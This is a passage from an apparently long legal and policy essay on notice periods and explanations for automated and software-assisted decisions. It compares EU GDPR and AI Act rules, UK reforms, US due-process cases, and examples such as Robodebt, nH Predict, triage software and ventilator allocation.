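That number covers one year and one ground, and leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud. Uber's stronger argument concerns human review, because Article 22 would not apply to a permanent removal that a person had properly considered. The courts will have to examine what the reviewers did. In 2023, Amsterdam's court of appeal found that human involvement in some earlier Uber removals had been little more than symbolic.

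According to the EDPB, Uber has stopped the violations. It has appealed, so no court has yet given a final ruling on the fine. Even if the fine is upheld, it will not compensate the drivers. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action in which some would seek compensation for income they lost eight years ago.

### A prohibition or a right to object

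Article 22(1) gives people "the right not to be subject to" a solely automated decision, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether this is a prohibition or a right that a person must invoke. If it is a prohibition, Weber's lender needs a contract, a law or his consent to rely on before the software decides. If Weber must invoke the right, the lender can let the software decide until he objects, and by then he may already have lost what he wanted the loan for. A prohibition also protects people who cannot object because they do not know that software is deciding about them.

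In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice agreed with the data protection authorities that Article 22 of the GDPR is a prohibition, and added that the individual need not invoke it. Luca Tosoni's *The right to object to automated individual decisions* (2021) had defended the other reading, that the article gives individuals a right they must invoke. The text does call it a right, and the article is in the GDPR's chapter on the rights of individuals. But the safeguards of Article 22(3) apply only where the operator relies on a contract or consent. Under Tosoni's reading, an operator with neither would not have to provide those safeguards until somebody objected, so it would, oddly, have fewer duties than one that had asked for consent.

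The European Commission proposed new wording in November 2025, in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It says a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" only if it meets one of the three existing exceptions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The logical difference is smaller than that suggests, because the new wording would still forbid all other solely automated significant decisions, without anyone having to object first. The risk is that judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, might read the same exceptions more broadly once they are conditions of a permission.

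The Commission's other change, which would matter more in practice, would let an operator treat automation as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise". The lender with two loan officers and 40 applications a week could automate every refusal, even if both officers had time to read the files. This contradicts the authorities' guidelines, which say that automation is not necessary if an effective and less intrusive alternative exists. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the authorities together, endorsed those guidelines in 2018. In a joint opinion of February 2026, the Board and the EU's data protection supervisor criticised other parts of the package, particularly a narrower definition of personal data. The Dutch government also warned that some of the amendments went beyond simplification and threatened core principles of data protection.

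National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, moved partly back towards the existing text. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, restored the "right not to be subject to" such a decision, but its explanatory recital still stated that an operator may automate a decision that a human could also take. The draft would therefore have kept the right's familiar wording while accepting much of the Commission's looser test for the most useful exception. The safeguards stayed the same and still included no right to an explanation or hold period.

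The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) describes the position's changes on personal data, AI training and cookies, but does not mention Article 22. The May draft shows the direction the governments were taking, but it is not the text they adopted, and its wording on Article 22 may have changed by October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and expects the European Parliament to adopt its own in February. The Parliament has more than 1,000 amendments to consider (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). Until both sides agree on a final text, the present Article 22 and the court's reading of it remain in force.

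Another part of the package could affect explanations more directly. The Commission wanted to let operators refuse or charge for an access request if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than data protection. Uber's drivers used access requests to defend their rights as workers, and a company could argue that a driver who wants his job back has a purpose other than data protection. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the package would weaken employees' data protection. The Council of the EU's May draft instead required the operator to demonstrate an abusive intention. That is safer for the driver, but the draft's examples of abuse include requests meant to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and an employer might see any request for evidence that way.

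### The UK's reversed default

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which apply from 5 February 2026. If Weber lived in Leeds, his lender could leave the refusal to software without showing that automation was necessary for a contract, that a law authorised it or that he had consented. The lender would still need an ordinary legal basis for using his data.

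Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires the operator to consider how far profiling produced the result. Article 22B keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data. It also bars operators from relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime. Under Article 22D, ministers can make further rules on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant decision.

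Article 22C requires safeguards that give people information about the decisions taken about them and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decisions. The EU's list of safeguards does not include providing this information. A British lender must therefore have a way of informing Weber about the decision, whereas a German one can wait until he makes an access request. But Article 22C does not require advance warning, because it refers to decisions already taken and sets no deadline.

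The UK has therefore dropped the requirement to justify automation before using it, and relies mainly on what people can do afterwards. This may matter little for Weber's loan, since he can apply elsewhere and a German lender could often rely on a contract anyway. The change is more serious for someone whose loss becomes permanent within days, because the operator no longer needs one of the three exceptions and the person depends on a review that may come too late.

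### Notices and explanations under the AI Act

Many people fall outside Article 22 because a human makes the final decision about them with software's help. The EU's AI Act covers many of them. It applies to "high-risk" uses of AI, which are listed in its Annex III. These include credit scoring, hiring, managing workers and assessing claims for public benefits.

Under Article 26(11), an organisation that uses such a system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must tell those people that it is using the system. The article does not expressly require the notice to come before the decision or to describe the system's logic. Its advantage over the GDPR notice is that it also covers decisions the system only helps to make. If a loan officer in Cologne reads Weber's file and gives real thought to the score, Weber has no rights under Article 22, but the bank must still tell him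 about the AI system.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation after an organisation has made a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must clearly and meaningfully explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Systems that manage critical infrastructure are exempt, and the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Someone who can get a full explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR must therefore use that article, but an applicant whose case a human decided with the help of an AI system can use Article 86.

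The GDPR gives the organisation a month to answer, but Article 86 sets no deadline. It also does not suspend the decision. A job applicant might learn how much the software's ranking influenced the recruiter months after someone else has started the job.

Articles 26 and 86 may also take effect at different times. Article 26 is in the chapter on high-risk systems, whose rules were postponed in July 2026 and now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in another chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the postponement covers only the high-risk chapter, Article 86 formally applies already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying them are in the postponed chapter. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before December 2027, while an applicant could answer that Annex III already lists credit scoring.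 Until a court or lawmakers settle the point, an applicant whose loan officer made the final decision cannot count on getting an explanation under either law.

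## Notice of a decision before it takes effect

Under the GDPR and the AI Act, an operator can usually act on a decision before explaining it. US constitutional law has required the explanation first for some public benefits since 1970, when officials still reviewed welfare files by hand.

### A hearing before welfare ends

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), 20 New Yorkers challenged how the city ended welfare payments. By then the city notified recipients before it stopped paying them. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified first had to discuss it with her. If a supervisor agreed with the caseworker, the city sent the recipient a letter with its reasons and gave her seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement, but could not speak to him or question anyone whose evidence counted against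 her. If he confirmed the decision, her payments stopped at once. She could have a full hearing afterwards, and the city would repay her if she won.

The city argued that the later hearing was enough. The Court disagreed because someone on welfare has nothing else to live on, so ending the payments may take away "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that losing the payments also makes the decision harder to contest, because a person who has to spend their days finding food is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy.

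The Court required the city to let a recipient present her case in person before it stopped her payments. The city had to give her timely notice with detailed reasons, and let her question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer. The official who heard her could not have taken part in the decision under review, and had to state his reasons and the evidence he relied on. The Court thought seven days' notice would often be enough, but that fairness might sometimes require more. It rejected written statements as a substitute because many recipients could not write effectively, and because a person who is speaking can respond to whatever seems to matter to the official.

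Justice Hugo Black objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were cheating, and would rarely get the money back. The majority agreed that the city probably could not recover such payments, but thought prompt hearings could limit the cost. Black also predicted that officials would investigate applicants for longer before granting them anything. If he was right, people like Finch's neighbour, who has never had an aide, wait longer for help because people like Finch are protected.

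### Why disability benefits came out differently

George Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968. In 1972, after reading reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, a state agency told him by letter that it had tentatively found he was no longer disabled. The letter gave reasons and offered him time to send more evidence. He replied that the agency had one diagnosis wrong and already had enough evidence that he was disabled. The agency disagreed, and his payments ended after July. He sued for the kind of hearing the Court had required in *Goldberg*.

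He lost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976) reproduces, the Supreme Court held that the procedure due to a person generally depends on three factors:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and the probable value of additional safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

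On the first factor, the Court noted that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, so recipients may have savings or a working spouse, and those with neither can apply for other aid. It admitted that the hardship could still be significant because a hearing decision took more than a year. On the second, it thought doctors' reports could be assessed well enough on paper, unlike disputes about a welfare recipient's honesty. On the third, it expected almost everyone to ask for a hearing if payments continued until then.

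The parties also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Claimants won 58.6 per cent of appeals against reconsidered decisions, but reversals came to only 12.2 per cent of all terminations, or 3.3 per cent excluding mistakes the agency corrected at the first review. The Court gave these figures little weight because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first official had misjudged the original file.

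Justice William Brennan noted in a dissent that a lender had foreclosed on Eldridge's home and a creditor had repossessed the furniture, leaving Eldridge, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed. The majority answered that procedures have to suit the typical case. A rule based on the type of decision will be wrong about some of the people it covers, as with the suspended driver who had $700 in the bank.

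In *Mathews*, Eldridge had received notice, reasons and a chance to reply before his payments stopped, and his representative could have read the whole file. The Court relied on these safeguards when it decided that he did not also need a prior hearing. The case therefore gives little support to an agency that sends its reasons only after it has stopped paying.

### Citron's objection

Citron, in *Technological Due Process* (2008), argues that the *Mathews* test works badly for software. She describes a woman in Colorado who applies for food stamps while staying with her sister. Federal law counts her as homeless if the arrangement is temporary and lasts no more than 90 days, but the state's software classifies her as not homeless. The caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, or the programmers may have written the rule wrongly. The software also includes a question about whether applicants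 are "beggars", which no federal or state policy requires, and her answer may have affected the result. Because the system keeps no record of its steps, she cannot find out which of these happened, even from a notice printed by the same software.

If an automated system is about to cut off a woman's food stamps, a hearing may not help her, because the official who conducts it is likely to trust the computer. To change his mind, she might need an expert to examine the code. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a court would compare the cost of the expert with what one person stands to lose. If the expert charges $30,000 and she would lose $2,400 a year, the court will probably not require one.

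Citron argues that the expert's work could benefit everyone whose case the software decides. If the same mistake affects 1,000 people, the expert's fee comes to $30 each, and once the programmers have fixed the code, later applicants benefit at almost no extra cost. With ordinary hearings, the agency has to pay for each one. A court that looks at a single case therefore counts the whole cost of examining the software but only a tiny part of the benefit.

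This argument is strong when the same fault affects many people, but not when a nurse has ticked the wrong box on one patient's form. Agencies may also have to pay for another examination when they change their software.

Courts can answer much of the objection while keeping the three factors if they count everyone the software affects. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016) was a class action for about 4,000 Idaho adults with developmental disabilities, none of whom could easily have paid alone for an analysis of the formula that set their Medicaid budgets. A federal judge examined the formula and held that it was too unreliable to satisfy due process.

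### Benefits that continue during an appeal

The Supreme Court noted in *Goldberg* that a state would not need to hold a preliminary hearing if it kept paying until the full hearing. Medicaid works this way. The agency must normally send notice at least 10 days before it acts, and if the patient asks for a hearing before the date of the change, it must continue her care until the hearing decision. If Finch answers the 1 March letter by 14 March and asks for a hearing, her aide keeps coming. If she asks on 20 March, the agency may restore her care while she waits but does not have to.

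Continuing benefits during an appeal lengthens the hold only for people who object. Suppose the agency sends 1,000 notices, 100 patients appeal, and each appeal takes three months. The agency pays for 300 extra months of care, whereas a three-month hold for everyone would add 3,000 months. But a patient who does not understand the letter, or is in hospital when it comes, loses her care on the planned date.

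Congress later gave people like Eldridge much of what the Court had refused them. Since 1983, someone whose disability benefits are ending because the Social Security Administration finds that his health has improved has been able to keep them until a judge at the agency decides his appeal. He usually has to ask for this within 10 days of receiving the notice.

A patient who loses may have to repay the cost. At $3,000 a month, three months of care would leave Finch owing $9,000, which may stop her from appealing even if she is right. A state may choose not to collect, and the Social Security Administration can waive repayment for someone who appealed in good faith, but Finch can't count on either when she decides whether to appeal. She needs the agency's reasons to judge her chances. If the letter says she lost because the nurse recorded that she can dress herself, she knows she has a good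 case, but she can't tell that from a letter saying only that she no longer meets the criteria.

### How long other operators have to wait

In the US, an employer must warn an applicant before rejecting them because of a background report, whereas a lender can refuse credit first and give its reasons afterwards. Suppose a warehouse's background report on Samuel Ortega includes a theft conviction that belongs to another man of the same name. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the warehouse must give Ortega a copy of the report and a summary of his rights before it turns him down.

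The Act doesn't fix the length of the hold period. In 1997 staff at the Federal Trade Commission suggested that five business days would be reasonable, and many employers use that figure. A dispute over the report can take 30 days, so the warehouse could lawfully hire someone else long before Ortega's record is corrected. His copy of the report may still save his job if he can show the manager that the convicted man has a different date of birth. The employer doesn't have to tell him which entry counted against him, which is a bigger problem with a 40-page report than with a two-page one.

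California's law on criminal records goes further than the federal rule by requiring an employer to identify the conviction and wait at least five business days, plus another five if the applicant disputes the record and says he is gathering evidence. The federal rule exempts investigations of suspected misconduct at work. For some transport jobs, it requires notice only after the refusal if the applicant applied remotely. It also does not apply when an employer ranks CVs with its own software and buys no outside report.

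EU law gives businesses that sell through online platforms much longer notice. Under a 2019 regulation on platforms and business users, a platform must send a seller its reasons at least 30 days before closing the seller's account. The reasons must include the specific facts and contract terms the platform relies on, and the seller must have a chance to clarify the facts through the platform's complaints process. The 30 days do not apply if a law requires the platform to act sooner, if national law gives it an overriding reason to end the contract at once, or if it can show that the seller has repeatedly broken its terms.

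The regulation lets the marketplace suspend the shoemaker's account without advance notice, as long as it gives its reasons by the time the suspension begins. During the suspension, she loses the same sales as if the account had been closed, so the 30 days' notice of closure protects her only if the marketplace keeps her shop open during that time.

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would repeal this regulation, which the Commission says newer laws mostly cover, but would keep the article on suspensions and closures until the end of 2032. The proposal is not yet law, so the shoemaker is still entitled to 30 days' notice. If she loses that right, the EU's Digital Services Act would still require platforms to give reasons for closing her account, but only by the time the closure takes effect.

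The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, covers people who drive, deliver or do other work through an app. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported a decision of this kind, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to answer. If it has violated his rights and cannot put the decision right, it owes him compensation. (The articles on reasons and review exclude workers who count as business users under the 2019 regulation.)

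The directive addresses the failing for which the Dutch authority fined Uber, but it allows a human to decide before hearing from the driver. A manager who sees only a map of a strange route can consider it carefully and still not know that the driver was avoiding a closed bridge. Phoning the driver before deciding would correct this, but the directive does not require it.

| Decision | Shortest hold period | What the notice contains | Main exceptions |
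|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid care reduced or ended (US) | 10 days, longer if the patient appeals in time | The change, specific reasons, rules relied on, right to a hearing | 5 days for probable fraud that the agency has verified |
| Job refused after a background report (US) | No fixed period; often 5 business days | Copy of the report and summary of rights | Misconduct investigations, some transport jobs |
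| Business user's account closed (EU) | 30 days | Specific facts and grounds | Legal duty, overriding national rule, repeated breaches |
| Platform worker's account suspended or closed (EU) | None | Written reasons | Workers who count as business users |
| Medicare-covered nursing care ended (US) | 2 days | Type of service, end date, how to appeal | Short stays, where notice comes at admission |

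These notice periods don't match the seriousness of the harm. The shoemaker gets 15 times as much notice as a patient recovering from a broken hip, who may be unable to get to the bathroom without help. The difference is easier to understand given what longer notice costs the operator. Keeping a shop page online for another month costs a marketplace very little, while each additional day in a nursing home costs hundreds of dollars.

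### Two days' notice in a nursing home

Ruth Calder, another invented patient, is 84 and learning to walk again in a nursing home after a hip operation. She has a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides her Medicare benefits. On Tuesday afternoon, a staff member gives her written notice that her coverage will end on Thursday.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Tuesday, 3 pm | Calder receives the notice |
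| Wednesday, noon | Deadline to ask for a fast appeal |
| Wednesday, end of the day | The insurer must send her its detailed reasons |
| Thursday | The reviewers normally decide; coverage ends if she loses |
| Friday | She pays for herself or leaves |

The reviewers work for a Quality Improvement Organization, an independent body under contract to Medicare. The insurer has to prove to them that ending Calder's coverage is correct. She can start the appeal with a free phone call, but she has only 21 hours, and her doctor's office is closed for most of that time. As with home care, the detailed reasons come only after she appeals. When they arrive on Wednesday evening, she has perhaps half a day to answer them. If she misses the noon deadline, she can still ask the same reviewers to look at her case. Until 2025, such late requests went to the insurer.

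The procedure's great advantage over slower ones is that appeals are decided about as quickly as the harm occurs. Calder may need only two days' notice because the reviewers take one day, whereas a rental applicant in California who has to wait 45 days for a human to consider her appeal would gain little from two weeks' notice. The procedure's weakness is that the detailed reasons come later than they could. The insurer must already have them when it decides to end Calder's coverage, so it could attach them to Tuesday's form and give her an extra day to prepare without paying for any more care.

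Coverage does not continue if she appeals further. Suppose the home charges $350 a day and the next review takes two weeks. To stay, she has to pay $4,900, which she will get back only if she wins. If she can't, she goes home, and winning two weeks later will not make up for the physiotherapy she missed while her hip was healing.

### The litigation over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*). His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action alleging that the company let a program called nH Predict decide when care should end. The program compares a patient with similar past patients to estimate how long the patient will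 need to stay.

The plaintiffs allege that the company required staff to follow these estimates whatever the patient's doctor advised. They also allege that when a patient won an appeal, the company immediately sent another denial. If that happened to Calder, she would win her appeal on Thursday, receive another denial the following week and have to start again, until she or her daughter gave up.

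The company denies that the program ends anyone's coverage. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that nurses and therapists who coordinate care use the estimates to plan for discharge and to help set dates for reviewing a patient's case. These coordinators can approve care, but only a doctor can refuse it, after an individual review. The company maintains that the doctor does not rely on nH Predict in that review.

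Even on this account the program has some influence, because coverage may end at a review and the estimate helps decide when the review takes place. Whether the result is an automated decision depends on how heavily the doctors rely on the estimate in practice. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, cites internal documents that set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the projected length. Such a target would put pressure on staff to follow the program's estimates, but it doesn't prove that the doctors did.

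The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let a lawsuit over Medicare benefits proceed even though none of the plaintiffs had completed the four levels of appeal normally required before suing. The judge reasoned that, if the allegations were true, patients had suffered irreparable harm and the repeated denials made the appeals futile. He distinguished an earlier case in which the court found no irreparable harm because benefits had continued during the appeal. He dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept those based on the company's written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions.

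In March 2026, the same court's *Order* (2026) required the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgment, but allowed the company to withhold the source code, the data and the medical guidelines behind it. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to show that software made the decisions but never learn whether its estimates were accurate. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the program and the subsidiary that runs it. Other changes at the company could have contributed to the increase. In September, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

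The best-known figure in the case is that patients won more than 90 per cent of their appeals, which many people wrongly quote as the program's error rate. According to Potter, the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. Of every 10,000 denials, 20 would then have led to an appeal and 18 to a reversal, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 were wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the true error rate could be far below 90 per cent and still far above the 0.18 per cent of denials that were reversed. The parties in *Mathews* had the same argument over 58.6 and 3.3 per cent.

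Figures for all Medicare Advantage insurers are more reliable, though they concern requests to approve treatment in advance rather than fast appeals like Calder's. Potter reports that insurers denied 3.2 million such requests in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12 per cent of these denials, and insurers reversed more than 80 per cent of those. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found similar shares for 2024. About one denial in ten was therefore reversed, and nearly nine in ten were never appealed. People who never appeal get little benefit from a right to do so before care ends. An insurer that wants to know how often it is wrong would have to check a sample of the denials that nobody appealed.

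### Notices that people could not use

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used the Robodebt scheme to claim back welfare payments. It sent many people a letter and gave them time to answer before it raised a debt, but a huge number of the debts were still wrong.

Suppose a student earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lives on benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those six months. The tax office's records show A$26,000 for the whole year. The software divided such totals by 26 fortnights, so it would attribute A$1,000 to every fortnight, including those when she was on benefits, and calculate that the government had overpaid her.

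The first letter gave people 21 days to confirm or correct their income online. Early versions of the letter did not explain the averaging. If the student correctly confirmed that she had earned A$26,000 that year, the system could average that amount and produce a debt. It did the same if she did not reply. She could prevent this only by supplying her earnings for each fortnight, sometimes from payslips several years old, and the letter did not make clear why the fortnightly figures mattered.

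*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024) recommends that a notice about a government decision contain enough detail for people to understand how the agency reached it and what they must present to contest it. The Robodebt letter did not give enough detail for either, so allowing people 60 days to respond instead of 21 would have helped very little.

Some people never saw a letter, including Deanna Amato, whose letter went to an old address. She learned of her A$2,754 debt when the government took her tax refund of about A$1,700. In 2019 the government conceded in her case that it could not lawfully base a debt on averaging alone. When a federal judge approved a settlement for the scheme's victims in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it. The government repaid the money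 and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud in benefit claims. The system spread people's earnings evenly over periods when their pay had varied. When it found a discrepancy, it sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they had stopped checking when their benefits ended. They had 10 days to answer, and the system treated silence as evidence of fraud. The state could then demand the money back with a penalty of four times the amount, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. The state collected these debts from wages and tax refunds.

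The agency later reviewed its findings of fraud. Of the 40,195 that the software had made alone, 85 per cent were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which an employee had played some part. The gap suggests that employees caught some mistakes but missed many, though it does not measure exactly how much they helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. In 2022, seven years after it had stopped letting the software decide alone, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

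Both systems nominally gave people a hold period, but neither sent a letter that reached the person and told her what the software had assumed. A sentence such as "we have assumed that you earned A$1,000 in each fortnight from January to June" would have let most people see the mistake at once.

### Fraud, danger and flight of assets

Sometimes a warning would defeat the purpose of the decision. If a bank tells a thief that it will freeze his account in a few days, he will move the money first. If inspectors find rotten chicken in a cold store, they cannot leave it on sale while the owner prepares his arguments. In 1908 the Supreme Court accepted that Chicago could seize such food first and hear the owner later.

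Courts have tried to keep these exceptions narrow. In *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man suing another over an alleged assault obtained a claim on the defendant's house without warning him. The Supreme Court held that this violated due process, partly because nothing suggested that the owner was about to sell or mortgage it. Fear that assets will vanish is a good reason to freeze a bank balance without notice, but a weak reason to put a claim on a house, and it doesn't apply to stopping someone's home care.

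An accusation of fraud made by software can't be enough to remove the right to notice. Suppose one claimant in 100 is cheating, and a program catches 90 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest people. Among 1,000 claimants, it will flag 9 of the 10 cheats and about 50 of the 990 honest people, so roughly 85 per cent of those it flags are innocent. Such a program might be quite useful for choosing which files to check, but if an agency used its results to skip the notice, most of the people who lost the chance to reply would have had a good answer.

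The Medicaid rule deals with this fairly well. An agency can shorten the notice from 10 days to five only if it has facts that indicate probable fraud and, where possible, has verified them through another source. The patient still gets a warning and can still ask for her care to continue. The EU's exception for business users is easier to abuse, because the platform judges whether a seller has repeatedly broken its terms. If its software wrongly marks three of the shoemaker's listings as counterfeit, the platform can count those mistakes as repeated breaches and close her account without waiting. It may then leave out its reasons as well, so she might not find out that it closed her account only because of those listings.

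An outside decision-maker can reduce this risk. Under the European Account Preservation Order, a creditor can have a debtor's bank account in another EU country frozen without warning, but must first persuade a court that there is a real risk the money will disappear. The creditor usually has to provide security to cover any damage if the freeze is unjustified. The freeze excludes amounts that national law protects for the debtor's living costs, and the debtor learns of the order soon afterwards and can challenge it. A platform or welfare agency that relies on its own software to detect fraud usually faces none of these checks.

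Danger to other people justifies acting immediately, but it rarely justifies withholding the reason for long. If a passenger reports on Saturday night that her driver smelled of alcohol, the platform should suspend him before he picks up anyone else. By Sunday morning he is off the road, so the platform can tell him the time of the trip and what the passenger alleged, without naming her. He may have a breath test from a police checkpoint that night, but he will only think to send it if he knows what he is accused of.

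## Triage and organ allocation

A patient whom a hospital ranks too low in a queue may die before they can object, whereas a suspended driver can send in a breath test afterward and lose only a night's fares. Delaying the allocation to give the patient time to object could also kill another patient who needs the same ventilator or organ.

The time hospitals have to make triage and allocation decisions varies widely. An emergency nurse sorts new arrivals within minutes. An intensive-care unit that has run out of ventilators has hours or days to decide who gets the next one. People who need a liver often wait months, but once a donor is available, hospitals have to find a recipient within hours.

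| Setting | What a patient can learn in time | What usually has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | The rules, and what the nurse has recorded about her | A detailed account of the software's output |
| Rationing of ventilators | The rules, her score and the time of her next assessment | A comparison with other patients |
| Transplant waiting list | The rules, her recorded data and roughly how she would rank | The reason a particular organ went to someone else |

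### Minutes in an emergency department

A patient who arrives without a pulse needs treatment before any explanation, and going first does her no harm. The dangerous mistakes affect people who get too low a priority, and most of them have time for an explanation. Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives sweating, with pain in his left shoulder. The nurse types "shoulder pain", the triage software suggests a low priority, and he sits in the waiting room for three hours with a heart attack that does more harm the longer he waits. If the nurse reads back what she typed and tells him how long he will probably wait, he can mention the sweating. This takes 20 seconds and would help him more than a list of the main factors behind the software's suggestion an hour later.

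Nurses also make triage mistakes without software. *Evaluation of the Emergency Severity Index in US Emergency Departments for the Rate of Mistriage* (2023), by Dana Sax and colleagues, examined 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments that used a standard five-level scale. Based on the care patients later needed, it concluded that nurses had set the priority too low in 3.3 per cent of visits and too high in 28.9 per cent.

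Software might catch some of these errors. Scott Levin and colleagues, in *Machine-Learning-Based Electronic Triage* (2018), tested a model on the records of 172,726 visits. It gave a higher priority to more than a tenth of the patients whom nurses had put in the middle level. Of those patients, 6.2 per cent had needed critical care or an emergency procedure, compared with 1.7 per cent of the middle level. A commercial version, TriageGO, shows the nurse a suggested priority and the main factors behind it, and the nurse decides whether to accept it.

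In *Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults in the Emergency Department* (2024), Christopher Williams and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the notes on 10,000 pairs of past patients and asked which patient in each pair was more urgent. Its answers matched the recorded priorities 89 per cent of the time. On 500 pairs that a doctor also judged, the model scored 88 per cent and the doctor 86. Today's models would probably do better. However, the test treats the recorded priority as correct, so a model that spotted Renner's heart attack would have been marked wrong. Like Levin's study, this one used old records, so no nurse acted on the output and no patient saw it.

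*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), by Stig Nikolaj Blomberg and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Copenhagen of software that analysed emergency calls as they happened and flagged suspected cardiac arrests. Dispatchers saw an alert for about half of the flagged calls, chosen at random. They recognised 93.1 per cent of the confirmed arrests with an alert and 90.5 per cent of those without one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The software missed 15 per cent of all confirmed arrests, and only 654 of the 5,242 calls it flagged turned out to be arrests.

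The alert gave the dispatcher no reasons, and the caller heard only her next question. That is probably the right amount of explanation when a man is lying on a kitchen floor. She can check the alert by asking whether he is breathing, which is quicker than reading why the software suspected cardiac arrest.

### Hours with too few ventilators

In a severe pandemic, a hospital may have fewer ventilators than patients who need them. The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) set out how hospitals should choose between these patients to save the most lives. Staff use a scale called SOFA to score how badly a patient's organs are failing, with up to four points for each of six organ systems. Someone with more than 11 points normally gets no ventilator while others need it. Staff reassess those who do get one after 48 hours and again after 120,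 and may take the ventilator away from a patient who isn't improving enough. According to the bioethicist Strosberg, an independent committee makes these decisions instead of the patient's own doctor. Although a nurse can work out the score on paper, a committee that has never met the patient will rely on it as heavily as on a computer's output.

The guidelines discuss two ways to review such decisions. A hospital can re-examine a single patient's case before it acts, or it can review many past decisions together to check whether staff applied the rules consistently and whether the rules worked.

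Only immediate review can save the patient. Suppose Tom Hale scores 13 because a clerk filed another man's blood test under his name, and his real score is 10. A colleague could find the mistake in ten minutes by checking the name on the laboratory report, but if a reviewer finds it in the autumn, Hale will already be dead.

But hearing an appeal also takes time from doctors who have none to spare, and while they deliberate, the ventilator either stands idle or stays with one patient while another who needs it goes without. Suppose a hospital refuses 20 patients a day and half of the families appeal. If three senior doctors spend an hour on each appeal, that takes 30 hours of their time a day. If one doctor checks only the data and the arithmetic, at ten minutes a case, it takes less than two hours. A committee that also heard arguments about whether the rules were fair might apply them differently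 to families who argue well.

Later review can find faults that no family could see. Deepshikha Ashana and colleagues (2021) studied patients at 27 hospitals and found that SOFA overestimated how likely Black patients were to die. A committee could recheck every Black patient's score, find no arithmetic errors, and still refuse ventilators to people who would have survived. Someone has to compare thousands of patients' scores with their outcomes to discover the overestimate.

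New York's guidelines recommend that families be able to appeal immediately, but only over procedural mistakes, such as the committee ignoring one of the criteria, and that hospitals regularly review their past decisions. A model policy that the University of Pittsburgh published in 2020 similarly limited appeals for patients who were refused a ventilator at the start, but allowed wider appeals before staff removed one. Greater El Monte Community Hospital's *Crisis Care Continuum Guidelines* (2021), from California, provides for "automatic review" as well as appeals, which matters for a patient who is unconscious and has no visitors.

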